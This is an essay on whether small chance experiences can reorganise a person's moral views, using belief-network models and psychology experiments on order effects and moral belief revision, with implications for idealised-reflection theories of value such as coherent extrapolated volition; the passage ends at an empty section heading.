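# Whether small differences in experience can reorganise a person's moral views, and what this means for extrapolating human values

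## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A person's moral views come from genes, upbringing, the surrounding culture, and a good deal of chance. Hardly anyone disputes that people with different histories end up disagreeing about right and wrong, but it is less clear how different those histories must be. If a small difference in experience can change someone's moral views across the board, then the views they would reach after long and careful thought may also depend on small accidents. This matters for theories of value that define what is good for a person, or for humanity, by those considered views, because what is good could then depend on such accidents too.

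Suppose two women, Ines and Mara, have the same genes, home, school and friends, and at nineteen would answer any moral question the same way. Then Mara has one experience that Ines does not, such as reading a certain book, making a new friend or spending a month in hospital. How far apart could their moral views be at fifty?

Mara and Ines may disagree only about the subject of the book. That would be a local change, meaning a change in one moral view, or a few closely related ones, that leaves the rest as they were. At the other extreme, they may disagree about punishment, charity, family duty and lying, although the book was about none of these. That would be a global reorganisation, meaning a lasting change in many moral views at once, including ones the triggering experience was not about. A moral view here is a judgement about a case, a general principle, or a weighting of values, and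 it is distinct from behaviour. If Mara gives up meat on her doctor's orders, that is not a change in her moral views.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls morality an accident of birth could mean any of these:

1. Moral views depend on accidents of biography.
2. A small accident can be enough.
3. Its effect spreads to views it was not about.
4. The difference survives careful reflection.

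These claims are easy to confuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) first says that moral views depend on genes, culture and life experience, which few would contest, and later adds tiredness, company and the film someone watched yesterday. It also says that idealised reflection would probably reach different conclusions depending on what a person encountered first. The essay acknowledges that many of its speculations are just-so stories until more evidence comes in. But supporting the claim about culture would take quite different evidence from supporting the claim about the film, and a reader can accept that moral views depend on biography while denying the rest.

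A woman who grew up in a devout village may think she would have different morals if she had grown up in a secular city. She can still deny that small chance events matter. She could argue that twenty years of sermons, neighbours and school lessons had a very large influence on her, and that missing church one Sunday would have changed nothing.

A man whose brother went to prison after an unfair trial now opposes long sentences, and he knows that without the trial he would probably favour them. His views on abortion, taxes and the treatment of animals have not changed. Whether the experience could have changed those too depends on how his views are connected. Some researchers model these connections as a belief network, in which views are points joined by links and a change in one view influences those linked to it.

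A moral difference that arises from a chance experience may not survive reflection. Suppose two doctors disagree about legalising euthanasia. One of them once watched relatives pressure a dying patient, and she expects legalisation to lead to more such pressure. The other never saw this happen and does not expect legalisation to increase it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity's moral views will converge, uses euthanasia as an example of a moral dispute that may really be about likely consequences. If the doctors disagree only about consequences, reflecting on good statistics would end their disagreement.

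### How small is small, and how global is global?

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) is often credited with starting the modern animal rights movement, is a real example. In 1970 he was a graduate student at Oxford. As he told Cherwell (2013), he sat down in Balliol hall next to someone who asked what was in the spaghetti sauce and took none when he learned that it contained meat. Singer asked him about it. According to Eaton's *Peter Singer* (2021), the student, a Canadian named Richard Keshen, replied that it was simply wrong to treat animals this way, and Singer "needed no more persuading". In *About Me*, Singer describes a slower change: a "chance lunch" introduced him to concerns about factory farming, he studied the issue more deeply, and he and his wife stopped eating meat in 1971.

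An event's size as a cause is better measured by how different the person's life would have been without it, allowing for whatever would have taken its place, than by how long the event lasted. *The Oxford Vegetarians* (Singer, 1982) describes Singer's encounters between 1969 and 1971 with a group of vegetarians that included Keshen, John Harris, and Roslind and Stanley Godlovitch. If Singer had sat at another table on the day of the lunch, he might well have heard the same argument from one of the others a month later. So the lunch itself may have made very little difference, while the circle of friends may have made a great deal.

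A small event can also change someone's moral views indirectly, by bringing about larger events. If Mara's book leads her to a reading group, the reading group to a new job, and the job to new friends, then the book was a small cause, but the friends may be responsible for most of the change in her moral views. In *Fortuity*, the psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied such chance encounters, argues that some of the most important determinants of life paths arise through trivial circumstances. He adds that people's interests and competencies affect what they can make of an opportunity. He is writing about the course of lives, and a changed career doesn't prove that someone's morals have changed. But his point about interests and competencies applies to moral views too, since another student might have heard Keshen's answer and thought no more about it.

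Whether a change is global depends first on how many views moved, which is hard to judge in Singer's case. In 1972 he published an essay arguing that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the global poor. Nothing in his account connects this argument to the lunch, and a person who already judged acts by their consequences could have reached both conclusions separately. His account does contain a clearer case of one change spreading to another view, but it began with a change in his general moral theory, not with the lunch. Singer has come to favour hedonistic utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by pleasure and suffering, over the preference utilitarianism he used to accept, which ranks them by how far they satisfy preferences. He reports that he is therefore reconsidering his older view that killing is a greater wrong when the victim can look ahead to a future.

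To count the changes properly, researchers would need to ask people the same long list of moral questions before and after an experience, and also ask a comparison group who never had it. The comparison group matters because people change their minds anyway and answer the same question differently from one week to the next. Researchers would also need to choose the questions carefully, because ten questions about animals may all measure one view, while a single question about a general principle may measure a view that settles hundreds of cases.

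How long a change lasts also matters. The essay *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* distinguishes processes in which early conditions keep mattering from those in which only recent history matters. If a film changes someone's answers to moral questions tonight but has no effect by the weekend, the process is of the second kind, however many answers changed.

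All three measures come in degrees, so any cut-off is partly a choice, but some results would be stronger evidence than others. Suppose a researcher randomly assigned a book to half of a large group of nineteen-year-olds, and five years later the readers differed from the rest in their views on punishment and family duty, topics the book didn't cover. That would be strong evidence that a small cause can reorganise moral views. A shift on the book's own topic a week after reading would be evidence only of a local change, and perhaps a brief one.

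### The route and the starting point

Two ideas from the study of dynamic processes help describe what happens to Ines and Mara. Path dependence means the end result depends on the route taken, including the order of experiences, and not just on what the person ends up knowing. Sensitivity to starting conditions means small differences at the start lead to large differences at the end.

*Path Dependence*, an essay by the political scientist Scott Page (2006), lists confusing early path dependence with sensitivity to starting conditions among five common misunderstandings. Page uses the second term for deterministic systems, in which one fixed rule applies repeatedly and a small gap widens at each step. If the gap doubles each time, a difference of one part in a thousand grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. Order doesn't matter here, since every step is the same. Early path dependence,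 by contrast, usually involves chance, and early events shift the odds of later ones without fixing them. Page's example is precedent in the common law, where past decisions carry weight but judges can overturn them.

Page defines "path dependence" more strictly than most writers. He reserves the term for processes in which the order of events can matter, and coins "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") for those in which only the collection of past events matters. He illustrates phat dependence with an urn that holds one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After many rounds the proportion of maroon balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere, such as 80% in one run and 63% in another. The early draws have a lasting effect on the result, but their order doesn't matter, because three maroon draws and one brown leave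 the same urn in any order.

If we change one rule so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, a run of maroon draws fills the urn with brown, which makes brown more likely next time. In the long run, the mix always returns to half and half. Page describes such a process as having outcome dependence, because what happens next depends on the past, but not equilibrium dependence, because where it settles does not. A person's moral views could behave like either urn. Seeing them shift after an experience does not show which, because the next draw depends on the past in both.

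This matters for Ines and Mara because of what reflection would do to the gap between them. At first they differ in what they have experienced: Mara has read the book and Ines has not. A thorough process of reflection would presumably give Ines the book too. From then on both have read the same things, and the only remaining difference is that Mara read this one at nineteen and Ines at fifty. If they still disagree because of it, the disagreement is a matter of path dependence. What began as an extra experience has turned into a difference of order. (This works better for a book than for an illness. Ines can learn everything there is to know about Mara's month in hospital without ever having been nineteen and frightened.)

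Page also gives a reason not to assume that such differences last. He cites the Ergodic Theorem, which applies to any process with a finite number of possible states, unchanging rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. Such a process has the same long-run pattern wherever it begins. Anyone who thinks an early accident can permanently change a person's moral views has to say which of these conditions fails.

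The rules by which people's views change may themselves change, because people become harder to move as they age. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests this, based on informal experience. It may also be impossible to get from some sets of views to others. The same essay describes "absorbing states", sets of views that a person can enter but never leave. Or there may be so many possible combinations that, as Page concedes, the long run takes too long to be meaningful.

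### Why it matters whether the difference survives reflection

The best-known account of careful moral reflection comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with their judgements about particular cases, keeping those they made when they were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain. They then look for general principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement clash, they revise one or the other, and continue until the two fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. For instance, someone may believe that it is always right to save the greater number, but also that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. These beliefs conflict, so the person has to revise at least one of them.

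The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, in which a person does little more than tidy up their starting judgements, from a wide one, in which they consider every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, and may give up any starting judgement. The wide version allows for what the philosopher Michael DePaul calls moral conversion, a comprehensive change of mind. It may still not correct for accidents of biography, even though any starting judgement can be revised. Rawls granted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the starting judgements, or the "course of reflection itself", may affect where the person ends up, but he set the matter aside.

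Philosophers disagree about whether moral reflection would bring people to the same views. Michael Smith holds that rational and informed people would come to agree, and points out that moral debate has tended to end in agreement in the past. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines his argument critically. Forethought's essay responds to this kind of optimism by comparing people who reflect on morality to two walkers. If the walkers set out from the same spot in slightly different directions, they will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People have so far done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement is weak evidence about where much more of it would lead. This comparison assumes that reflection doesn't steer people towards the same views. If reflection mostly corrects factual errors, as with the two doctors, their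 views may converge.

Someone who believes in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks would find lasting disagreement between Ines and Mara awkward but familiar, and would conclude that at least one of them is wrong. Other philosophers define a person's values by an idealisation procedure, which is a specified way of improving someone's knowledge and reasoning, and treat its output as what the person should value. Ideal adviser theories are one family of such views. They hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which extends the idea to everyone. Under CEV, a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would want after ideal reflection, so far as those wishes agree.

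On views like these, there is no independent standard for checking whether someone's reflected values are correct. If Mara's reflected values differ from Ines's only because of when each read a book, then what is good for each of them differs for that reason too. The same problem can arise for Mara alone. If her reflection were run twice with the same books in a different order, and she reached different values each time, a theory that defines her values by the result would need some account of which result is hers.

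## How a change in one view could spread to others

A book about animals could change what Mara thinks about lying only if her views on the two subjects are linked strongly enough for a change in one to affect the other. We can use models of belief networks to work out the conditions under which a small change would spread through her views, but not to predict how far her views would move.

### Values, links and verdicts

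In the appendix to his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on moral multiplicity, Brian Tomasik sketches a simple belief network. Each concept has a positive or negative value, and each link between two concepts has a weight. A person's verdict on something is the sum of the values of the concepts linked to it, each multiplied by the weight of its link.

His main example is abortion. Suppose a woman gives murder a value of -10 and links abortion to murder with a weight of 2, so murder contributes -20 to her verdict on abortion. She also cares somewhat about bodily autonomy, which counts in abortion's favour, but murder and the Catholic Church's opposition outweigh it. A man may have the same concepts with different numbers. He doesn't believe that abortion is murder, so that link contributes nothing, however much he hates murder. He values autonomy more than she does, and he dislikes the Church,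 so its opposition counts slightly in abortion's favour.

In this model, some changes affect more verdicts than others. If someone persuades the man that abortion is murder, only his verdict on abortion changes, because nothing else depends on the link between abortion and murder. But if he comes to value bodily autonomy more, every verdict linked to autonomy changes. Suppose, for illustration, that its value rises from 3 to 6, and that it has links of weight 2 to abortion, 2 to assisted dying and 1 to drug use. His verdicts then rise by 6, 6 and 3, even if he was only thinking about abortion at the time.

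A verdict can also change the considerations behind it. Tomasik imagines a nature lover who values rainforest conservation at +10, which matches the weighted sum of everything she links to it. Then she learns that nature is full of immense suffering, and that this suffering is unfair. Once she adds these facts, the sum no longer comes to +10. She could lower her rating of conservation, but instead she changes the considerations until they add up to +10 again. She reclassifies the suffering as unintentional, decides that unintentional suffering isn't bad, gives less weight to nature's injustice, and adds a consideration about the virtues of parasitism.

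The new facts have not changed her verdict on rainforests, but the claims she added to defend it conflict with her other moral views. Tomasik asks why it is bad for malaria to infect people if parasites are good, and what is wrong with a drunk driver accidentally killing a pedestrian if unintentional suffering is fine. She must either change her mind about drunk drivers or withdraw the claims, which would make her view of rainforests hard to defend again. Either way, a fact about wild animals now bears on what she thinks about road deaths.

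A change can spread this way only if basic principles and verdicts influence each other. If influence ran only from principles to verdicts, a new verdict about rainforests could never affect anything else. Tomasik considers a one-way network like this but thinks a two-way one is more realistic, because people don't seem to have fixed axioms and will usually revise any view that conflicts too strongly with the rest.

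Tomasik acknowledges that the model has problems and says he isn't sure how it should work. For example, influence can't be equally strong in both directions. If bodily autonomy were linked only to abortion, and took its score from its neighbours in the same way that abortion does, a woman who strongly opposed abortion would end up despising bodily autonomy. Tomasik suggests that real concepts have many other links, which might prevent this, or that a link's weight might differ by direction. He doesn't claim the model is fully accurate, or that all moral reasoning works this way. The model also can't predict whether the conservationist will give up her view of rainforests or her view of drunk drivers.

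### Networks that settle

Tomasik likens his model to a Hopfield network, which does have exact rules. The physicist John Hopfield described the network in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) as a model of memory. Its units are either on or off, and are joined by links of positive or negative strength. At random moments, each unit adds up the strengths of its links to the units that are on. It switches on if the total is above a threshold and off if the total is below it. When one unit switches, the totals for the others change, so they may switch too.

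A settled state is a pattern in which no unit would switch. Hopfield showed that the network always reaches one if every link is equally strong in both directions. He defined a quantity, like energy in physics, that falls with every switch. It can't keep falling forever, so the switching must stop. The network settles like a ball rolling downhill into a nearby valley, which may not be the deepest one.

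Hopfield also ran simulations in which links could be stronger in one direction than the other, as Tomasik suggests they might be. Networks of 30 units, which have about a billion possible states, still usually settled. A few repeated a short cycle or moved among a handful of similar states. When he started one network with random link strengths from 50 random states, every run ended in one of two or three ways.

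In another simulation, Hopfield chose the link strengths so that the network stored five patterns, and then started it from altered copies of them. When the starting state differed from the nearest pattern in five units or fewer, the network returned to that pattern more than 90% of the time. When twelve units differed, it did so about 20% of the time. If the starting state resembled several patterns, which one the network reached depended on chance.

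If moral views behaved like this model of memory, most small experiences would have no lasting effect, because when one view changed, the person's other views would reverse the change. A small experience would have a large effect only on someone whose views were already halfway between two patterns. But moral views may not behave like the model at all.

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, apply a similar model to reasoning and count Rawls's reflective equilibrium among its uses. In the moral case, the elements are principles and particular judgements, and a person accepts or rejects each one. A positive constraint joins two elements that fit together, such as a principle and a judgement it justifies. The person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint joins two elements that conflict, and is satisfied by accepting one and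 rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent set of views satisfies the greatest total weight.

Finding the most coherent set is hard, because there are more than 10^30 ways to accept some of 100 elements and reject the rest, too many to check. Thagard and Verbeurgt compare several shortcuts, including a network in which each element has an activation between -1 and +1. All the elements start with the same small activation. In each round, an element's activation decays slightly, and also moves towards +1 if the weighted sum of its neighbours' activations is positive, or towards -1 if it is negative. When the activations stop changing, the person accepts the elements whose activation is above zero. Thagard and Verbeurgt had already built networks of this kind to model scientific and legal arguments, some with more than 150 propositions, and all of them settled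 in fewer than 200 rounds. But a network may never settle, or may settle on a set that isn't the most coherent.

Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe a cruder method, in which a person decides whether to accept each element in turn and never reconsiders. Their example uses scientific hypotheses, but it works just as well with moral principles. Suppose one principle justifies two of Mara's judgements, and a rival principle justifies only one. If she considers the rival first and accepts it, she will later reject the better principle because the two conflict. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend this method, but they suspect that limits of attention and memory lead people to reason in a similar way, and they call for experiments to test this.

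There is some evidence that people's minds work like the network. Thagard and Verbeurgt cite studies in which the activations in such models correlated strongly with people's confidence in explanations and stereotypes, although neither of these is a moral view. In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell extend the approach to everyday moral judgement. They argue that people reach moral verdicts by making their views about rights, duties and the relevant facts fit together, so a verdict can change the beliefs that led to it.

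A set of views might be coherent and still have nothing to do with reality, so the working models that Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss also favour some elements independently of the rest. In science, these are the results of observation and experiment, which get priority, though a person may still reject them if they fit badly with everything else. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that it is less obvious how to justify an ethical judgement, such as that it is permissible to eat some animals but not people. But moral views clearly can have independent psychological support. A strong gut reaction, a religious rule or a vivid memory can keep a view in place whatever the person's other views are.

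### Five linked views

To see when a change in one view spreads to others, suppose Ines and Mara each have views on five subjects, with only two possible positions on each.

| Subject | +1 | -1 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Wrongdoers deserve to suffer | Punishment is only for preventing harm |
| Charity | Giving a lot is admirable but optional | The rich have a duty to give a lot |
| Animals | Eating them is fine | Eating them is wrong |
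| Family | Your own family comes first | Strangers matter just as much |
| Lying | Lying is wrong even when it helps | Lying is fine when it does more good |

The views in the +1 column are roughly those of conventional morality, and those in the -1 column are roughly utilitarian, so views in the same column support each other. The rule for updating a view is much like Hopfield's:

new value = the sign of [0.5 × (sum of the other four views) + independent support]

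The 0.5 is the strength of the links. The view becomes +1 if the total is positive and -1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, the view stays as it is.

At nineteen, neither woman has independent support for any of these views. Both are conventional (+) about punishment, charity and animals, and utilitarian (-) about family and lying, or (+, +, +, -, -) in the order of the table. Ines's view on family changes first. Her other four views are three pluses and a minus, which add up to +2. Half of this is +1, so her view on family becomes plus. Her view on lying then becomes plus in the same way. For each of her first three views, the other four initially cancel out, so she has no reason to change it. She ends up with conventional views on all five.

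Mara reads her book before any of this happens, and it changes her view on animals, leaving her at (+, +, -, -, -). Her other four views now add up to -2 against her view on punishment, so that view becomes minus, and then her view on charity does too. She settles at minus on all five views. The book was only about animals, but she and Ines now disagree about everything in the table.

If Mara had read the same book a year later, all five of her views would already have settled at plus, like Ines's, and the book would have made no lasting difference. It would have changed her view on animals, but her other four views would have added up to +4 and changed it back. Two changed views would also have reverted, and it would have taken three to change the other two. So path dependence can arise even with five views.

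Suppose the later book is more powerful, and gives Mara an independent reason against eating animals that never fades. The other four views can push back with a strength of at most 2, so if her new reason is stronger than this, her view on animals stays at minus. The other four views stay at plus, because each has three pluses and only one minus among its neighbours. Mara now has a lasting belief that eating animals is wrong, but her views on punishment, charity, family and lying are still conventional.

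Independent support can also prevent any spread. If each view has independent support of strength 2.5, in either direction, the other four views can never overturn it. The women could then change their minds about animals without changing their views about lying. A person's other views can overturn a view only if the combined strength of its links to them is greater than its independent support.

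The effect also depends on which views are linked. Suppose we cut the links between the first three subjects and the last two. At nineteen, both women would already be in a settled state at (+, +, +, -, -). If the book then changed Mara's view on animals, her views on punishment and charity would reverse the change, and she and Ines would still agree about all five subjects. With all the links in place, the same book at the same age led them to disagree about all five.

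In this model, a small change can reorganise everything only if the views are tightly linked and have little independent support, and the person is near a tipping point, where a change in one view can determine which way the rest go. It is easy to be near a tipping point with only five views, because 20 of the 32 possible patterns are split three to two. With 101 views linked in the same way, only about 16% of the possible patterns are split as evenly as 51 to 50. The example therefore makes global reorganisation look easier than it would be for someone with hundreds of moral views. Only experiments can settle whether real moral views are linked tightly enough for this to happen.

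The example also gives every view the same influence, but a general principle may affect other views far more than a view on one subject does. Suppose one of the five had links of strength 2, instead of 0.5, to each of the others. If it moved to minus and stayed there, it would contribute -2 to each of the other four. Each of those would receive at most +1.5 from the remaining three, so all four would move to minus too. Singer's reconsideration of killing, after he changed his general theory, fits this pattern. But a central view like this is also hard to move, because the other four hold it in place with a combined strength of 8. Overcoming that would probably take years of argument rather than a single lunch.

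The psychologists Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, argue that people's reasoning goes wrong when elements or links given too much weight dominate their network. They use this to explain the halo effect, in which one good quality in a person improves our opinion of their other qualities. Moral views may work similarly. If Mara gives one principle too much weight, the changes that spread from it needn't be improvements, even if they make her views more coherent.

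### Rules of thumb that harden into values

So far each view's independent support has been fixed, but it could also grow over time. In *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests one way this might happen. When people face a complicated problem such as how to discourage crime, few try to work out which punishments would deter offenders. Most rely on a rule of thumb, which may be no more than feeling angry when someone wrongs them. The anger can turn into a belief that the world is out of balance until someone avenges the crime. What began as a way of reducing crime may eventually become a basic value, so that the person believes wrongdoers must suffer whether or not this prevents future crimes.

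Alexander thinks experience affects how far this process goes, along with education, intelligence and temperament. He describes his great-grandmother, usually a kind and forgiving woman, who became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered. One family story is weak evidence, and Alexander wrote the essay to make value differences seem less fundamental. He thinks most people have both the rule of thumb and some of the explicit reasoning, and differ in how much they rely on each. But if he is right that rules of thumb harden into values, this hardening could widen early differences between people.

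Suppose a burglar breaks into Mara's flat when she is twenty, and she comes to favour long sentences because she thinks they deter burglars. Good statistics could still change her mind. If Ines disagrees with her, it may be only about the facts, as with the two doctors who disagreed about euthanasia. By forty, Mara may believe that burglars deserve long sentences regardless of deterrence, and statistics about deterrence would no longer affect her view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik describes a similar process in which people who go through the same chain of moral reasoning often enough develop a mental shortcut and stop doing the calculation.

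In the five-view example, a view that hardens gains independent support, which protects it from the person's other views while it permanently pushes them in its own direction. One view fixed at minus wasn't enough to move the other four. If a second view hardens at minus, each of the remaining three has two pluses and two minuses among its neighbours. They stay at plus only because of the rule about ties. The slightest push towards minus on any one of them, even a temporary one, will now turn all three to minus. To a friend, it would look as if a trivial event had overturned Mara's moral outlook, although the two views that made this possible might have hardened years before.

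## Experiments on whether changing one moral view changes others

People's moral views tend to cluster. In many countries, someone who opposes abortion is more likely than average to oppose assisted dying too. Surveys find these clusters by comparing different people at one moment. They don't show whether the two views are linked in a person's belief network, so that an argument that changed someone's mind about abortion would, over time, also shift their view of assisted dying.

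### Views that go together but don't move together

Suppose there are two villages of equal size. In the first, 80% of people oppose assisted dying and 80% oppose legal cannabis. In the second, both figures are 20%. Within each village, people who oppose assisted dying are no more likely than their neighbours to oppose legal cannabis. A researcher who surveyed both villages together would still find that 68% of those who oppose assisted dying also oppose legal cannabis, compared with 32% of everyone else. The correlation exists because each village influences both views. If a visiting speaker persuaded one villager to accept assisted dying, that villager would have no reason to change her view on cannabis.

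Political parties, churches and groups of friends can all do what the villages do here. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and colleagues asked Americans for their policy preferences and used a game with rewards to measure whether they knew what other liberals or conservatives expected them to believe. A fair number of those with ideologically mixed views knew which opinions were supposed to go together but held a different combination anyway.

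Conversely, views can be linked within people but uncorrelated across them. If one woman gives up meat because she decides all life is sacred, she may also turn against abortion. If another gives it up because she decides only suffering matters, she may come to see early abortion as harmless. Both would have changed their minds about meat and abortion, but in a survey their opposite shifts on abortion would cancel out.

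To find out whether a change spreads, researchers have to change one view in a randomly chosen group of people and then measure their other views. Few have done this with moral views, but several experiments come close.

### One verdict and six arguments

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to judge a fictional lawsuit. An investor called Smith had posted a negative message about a software company on an online bulletin board. The company's share price collapsed, it went bankrupt, and it sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed about whether the message was well-founded, whether it caused the collapse, what Smith's motive was, whether he had broken a company rule, whether society should regulate speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone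 system, which it doesn't.

In the first experiment, 54 students rated similar claims before hearing about the case, and rated the arguments again after giving a verdict. Holyoak and Simon excluded six who had changed sides. Of the other 48, 26 decided for the company and 22 for Smith. On a scale from -5 to +5, with positive numbers favouring the company, the two groups started close together, at 0.37 and -0.20, and ended at 1.42 and -1.56. At the start, the students' positions on the six points were largely unrelated. By the end, students who sided with the company on one point tended to side with it on the rest, although whether a message was true has no logical bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper.

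Half of the students also rated the arguments before giving a final verdict, and most of the shift had already happened by then. So the students weren't just defending a decision they had already made. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001), Simon, Pham and colleagues found the same kind of shift in students who were only trying to memorise or understand the case.

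These results don't show that changing one view changed the others, because the students chose their own verdicts. Holyoak and Simon's third experiment is better evidence. They randomly assigned 64 students to read either that Smith had a history of honest concern for the companies he invested in or that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. This information was directly relevant only to his motive. Of the students who read that he was unscrupulous, 78% found for the company, compared with 28% of the others. The two groups' ratings on the remaining points, which had been almost the same beforehand, ended up differing by about 1.6 on the 11-point scale.

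Smith's character clearly affected whether students thought his message was well-founded, whether it had caused the collapse and whether he had broken the company's rule. But the differences on regulating speech and on the newspaper comparison were too small to rule out chance. Of the six questions, these two come closest to general views a person might take away from the case, and only the one on regulating speech is plainly about what society ought to do. So the experiment is much better evidence that a change spreads among beliefs about what happened than that it spreads among values.

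The same students then judged a second case, in which a different firm and its employees disagreed about bonuses. The only issue the two cases shared was whether the firm was more like a newspaper or a telephone company, with each side using one of the comparisons. If the first case had made students favour the newspaper comparison, they might now favour whichever side used it. Of those who had read that Smith was unscrupulous, 66% favoured that side, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second case also raised the question of whether the employees or a new computer system deserved credit for the firm's profits. Surprisingly, students who had read that Smith was unscrupulous leaned more towards the newspaper side on this too, by about 0.7 points on the 11-point scale. Reading about Smith's bad character had slightly changed their opinion of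 what other people had earned, though they made both judgements within the same 50 minutes.

Holyoak and Simon also found weak evidence that people may not notice such changes. They collected first ratings from 19 students a week before the students read the case, and asked them to recall those ratings a week after the verdict. Students who had sided with Smith remembered an average of -1.32, when their actual average was -0.30. Students who had sided with the company remembered theirs almost exactly. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

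*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) found similar shifts in another complicated legal case. The pattern held across different strengths of evidence, standards of proof and participant attitudes. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their evaluation of the facts changed to match.

These experiments show that the two-way influence in the network models also occurs in people, at least while they are working towards a decision. But the arguments in a legal case are connected because they all count for or against one verdict. Mara's views on punishment and on lying to her mother don't have to support a shared conclusion, and she may go for years without thinking about both at once. The students also had little at stake, and most had probably never considered whether the Internet is like a telephone. Their views on abortion or family duty would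 probably have had more independent support, and so been harder to change.

### From a case to a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether thinking about one case could change people's belief in a general moral principle. The principle was that in life-or-death situations you should take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with it strongly, but nearly everyone also thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Horne and colleagues expected people to agree less with the principle after thinking about the surgeon.

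They recruited 195 people online. Each person judged six short stories. About half read the surgeon story last, and the rest, the control group, did not read it. Everyone then rated several statements, including the principle, on an unmarked slider. About six hours later, 67 people came back and rated the principle again. Those who had read about the surgeon agreed with it less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations in the first rating and 0.59 in the second. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Two-thirds of the participants did not return, but their first ratings had not differed reliably from those of the people who did.

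Horne and colleagues ran a second experiment, which 117 people completed, to check whether people had lowered their ratings only because the question came straight after the story, and had then repeated their answers in the evening. The researchers asked some participants about the principle only in the evening. If you picked one person at random from the control group and one from the group who had read about the surgeon, the person from the control group would have agreed more with the principle 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. So some people seem to have revised their belief without anyone prompting them.

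It is less clear what they revised. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people may not at first have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. If so, they may have learned from the story what the sentence implied without changing what they valued. Their view of the surgeon probably wasn't new. The story led them to compare it for the first time with a principle they already held, and they became less sure of the principle. The experiment also measured the effect on only this principle. The other statements were there to disguise the experiment's purpose, so we can't tell whether people who became less sure about saving the most lives also changed their minds about charity or punishment.

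The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied a smaller cause, the order in which people read two stories. A difference in judgement produced only by the order of cases or arguments is called an order effect. In one of their stories, someone can push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a runaway trolley. In another, someone can save the five by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. People who read the footbridge story first tend to condemn the pushing, and then judge flipping the switch more harshly than they otherwise would. Reading the switch story first has much less effect on how they judge the pushing.

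In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They also found that the order in which the philosophers read the cases could affect which general principles they later accepted. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. The doctrine was accepted by 62% of the philosophers who had read about the switch first, compared with 46% of those who had read about the footbridge first. The second group had just judged the two cases more alike, so they had less need for a principle that separates them. Order also affected the philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, which concerns whether a drunk driver who kills someone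 is more to blame than one who gets home safely, but not their views on a principle about harmful acts and omissions.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise or careful reflection would make the order effects smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The order affected philosophers no less than the others, including philosophers who specialised in ethics or said they already had stable views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider arguments on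 both sides and other versions of each story, and made them wait before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effect was no smaller.

The follow-up did not reproduce the effect on the philosophers' principles. 59% accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading about the switch first, and 62% after reading about it second. The follow-up differed from the original in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of 2012, too few for a fair comparison. Still, the simplest reading is that the order of the stories reliably affects how people judge a closely related case, and that its effect on their principles is weaker or depends on the details.

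The 2015 study found one other sign of spread. Some participants read a version of the footbridge story in which the man falls through a trapdoor when someone pulls a lever. The doctrine of double effect treats this the same as the push, because both use his death as a means. But among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who had read about the push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read about the trapdoor. Reacting to the physical contact may have made the first group favour a principle that has nothing to do with it. The philosophers' answers differed in the same direction, but the difference could be due to chance.

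### Answers that researchers secretly reversed

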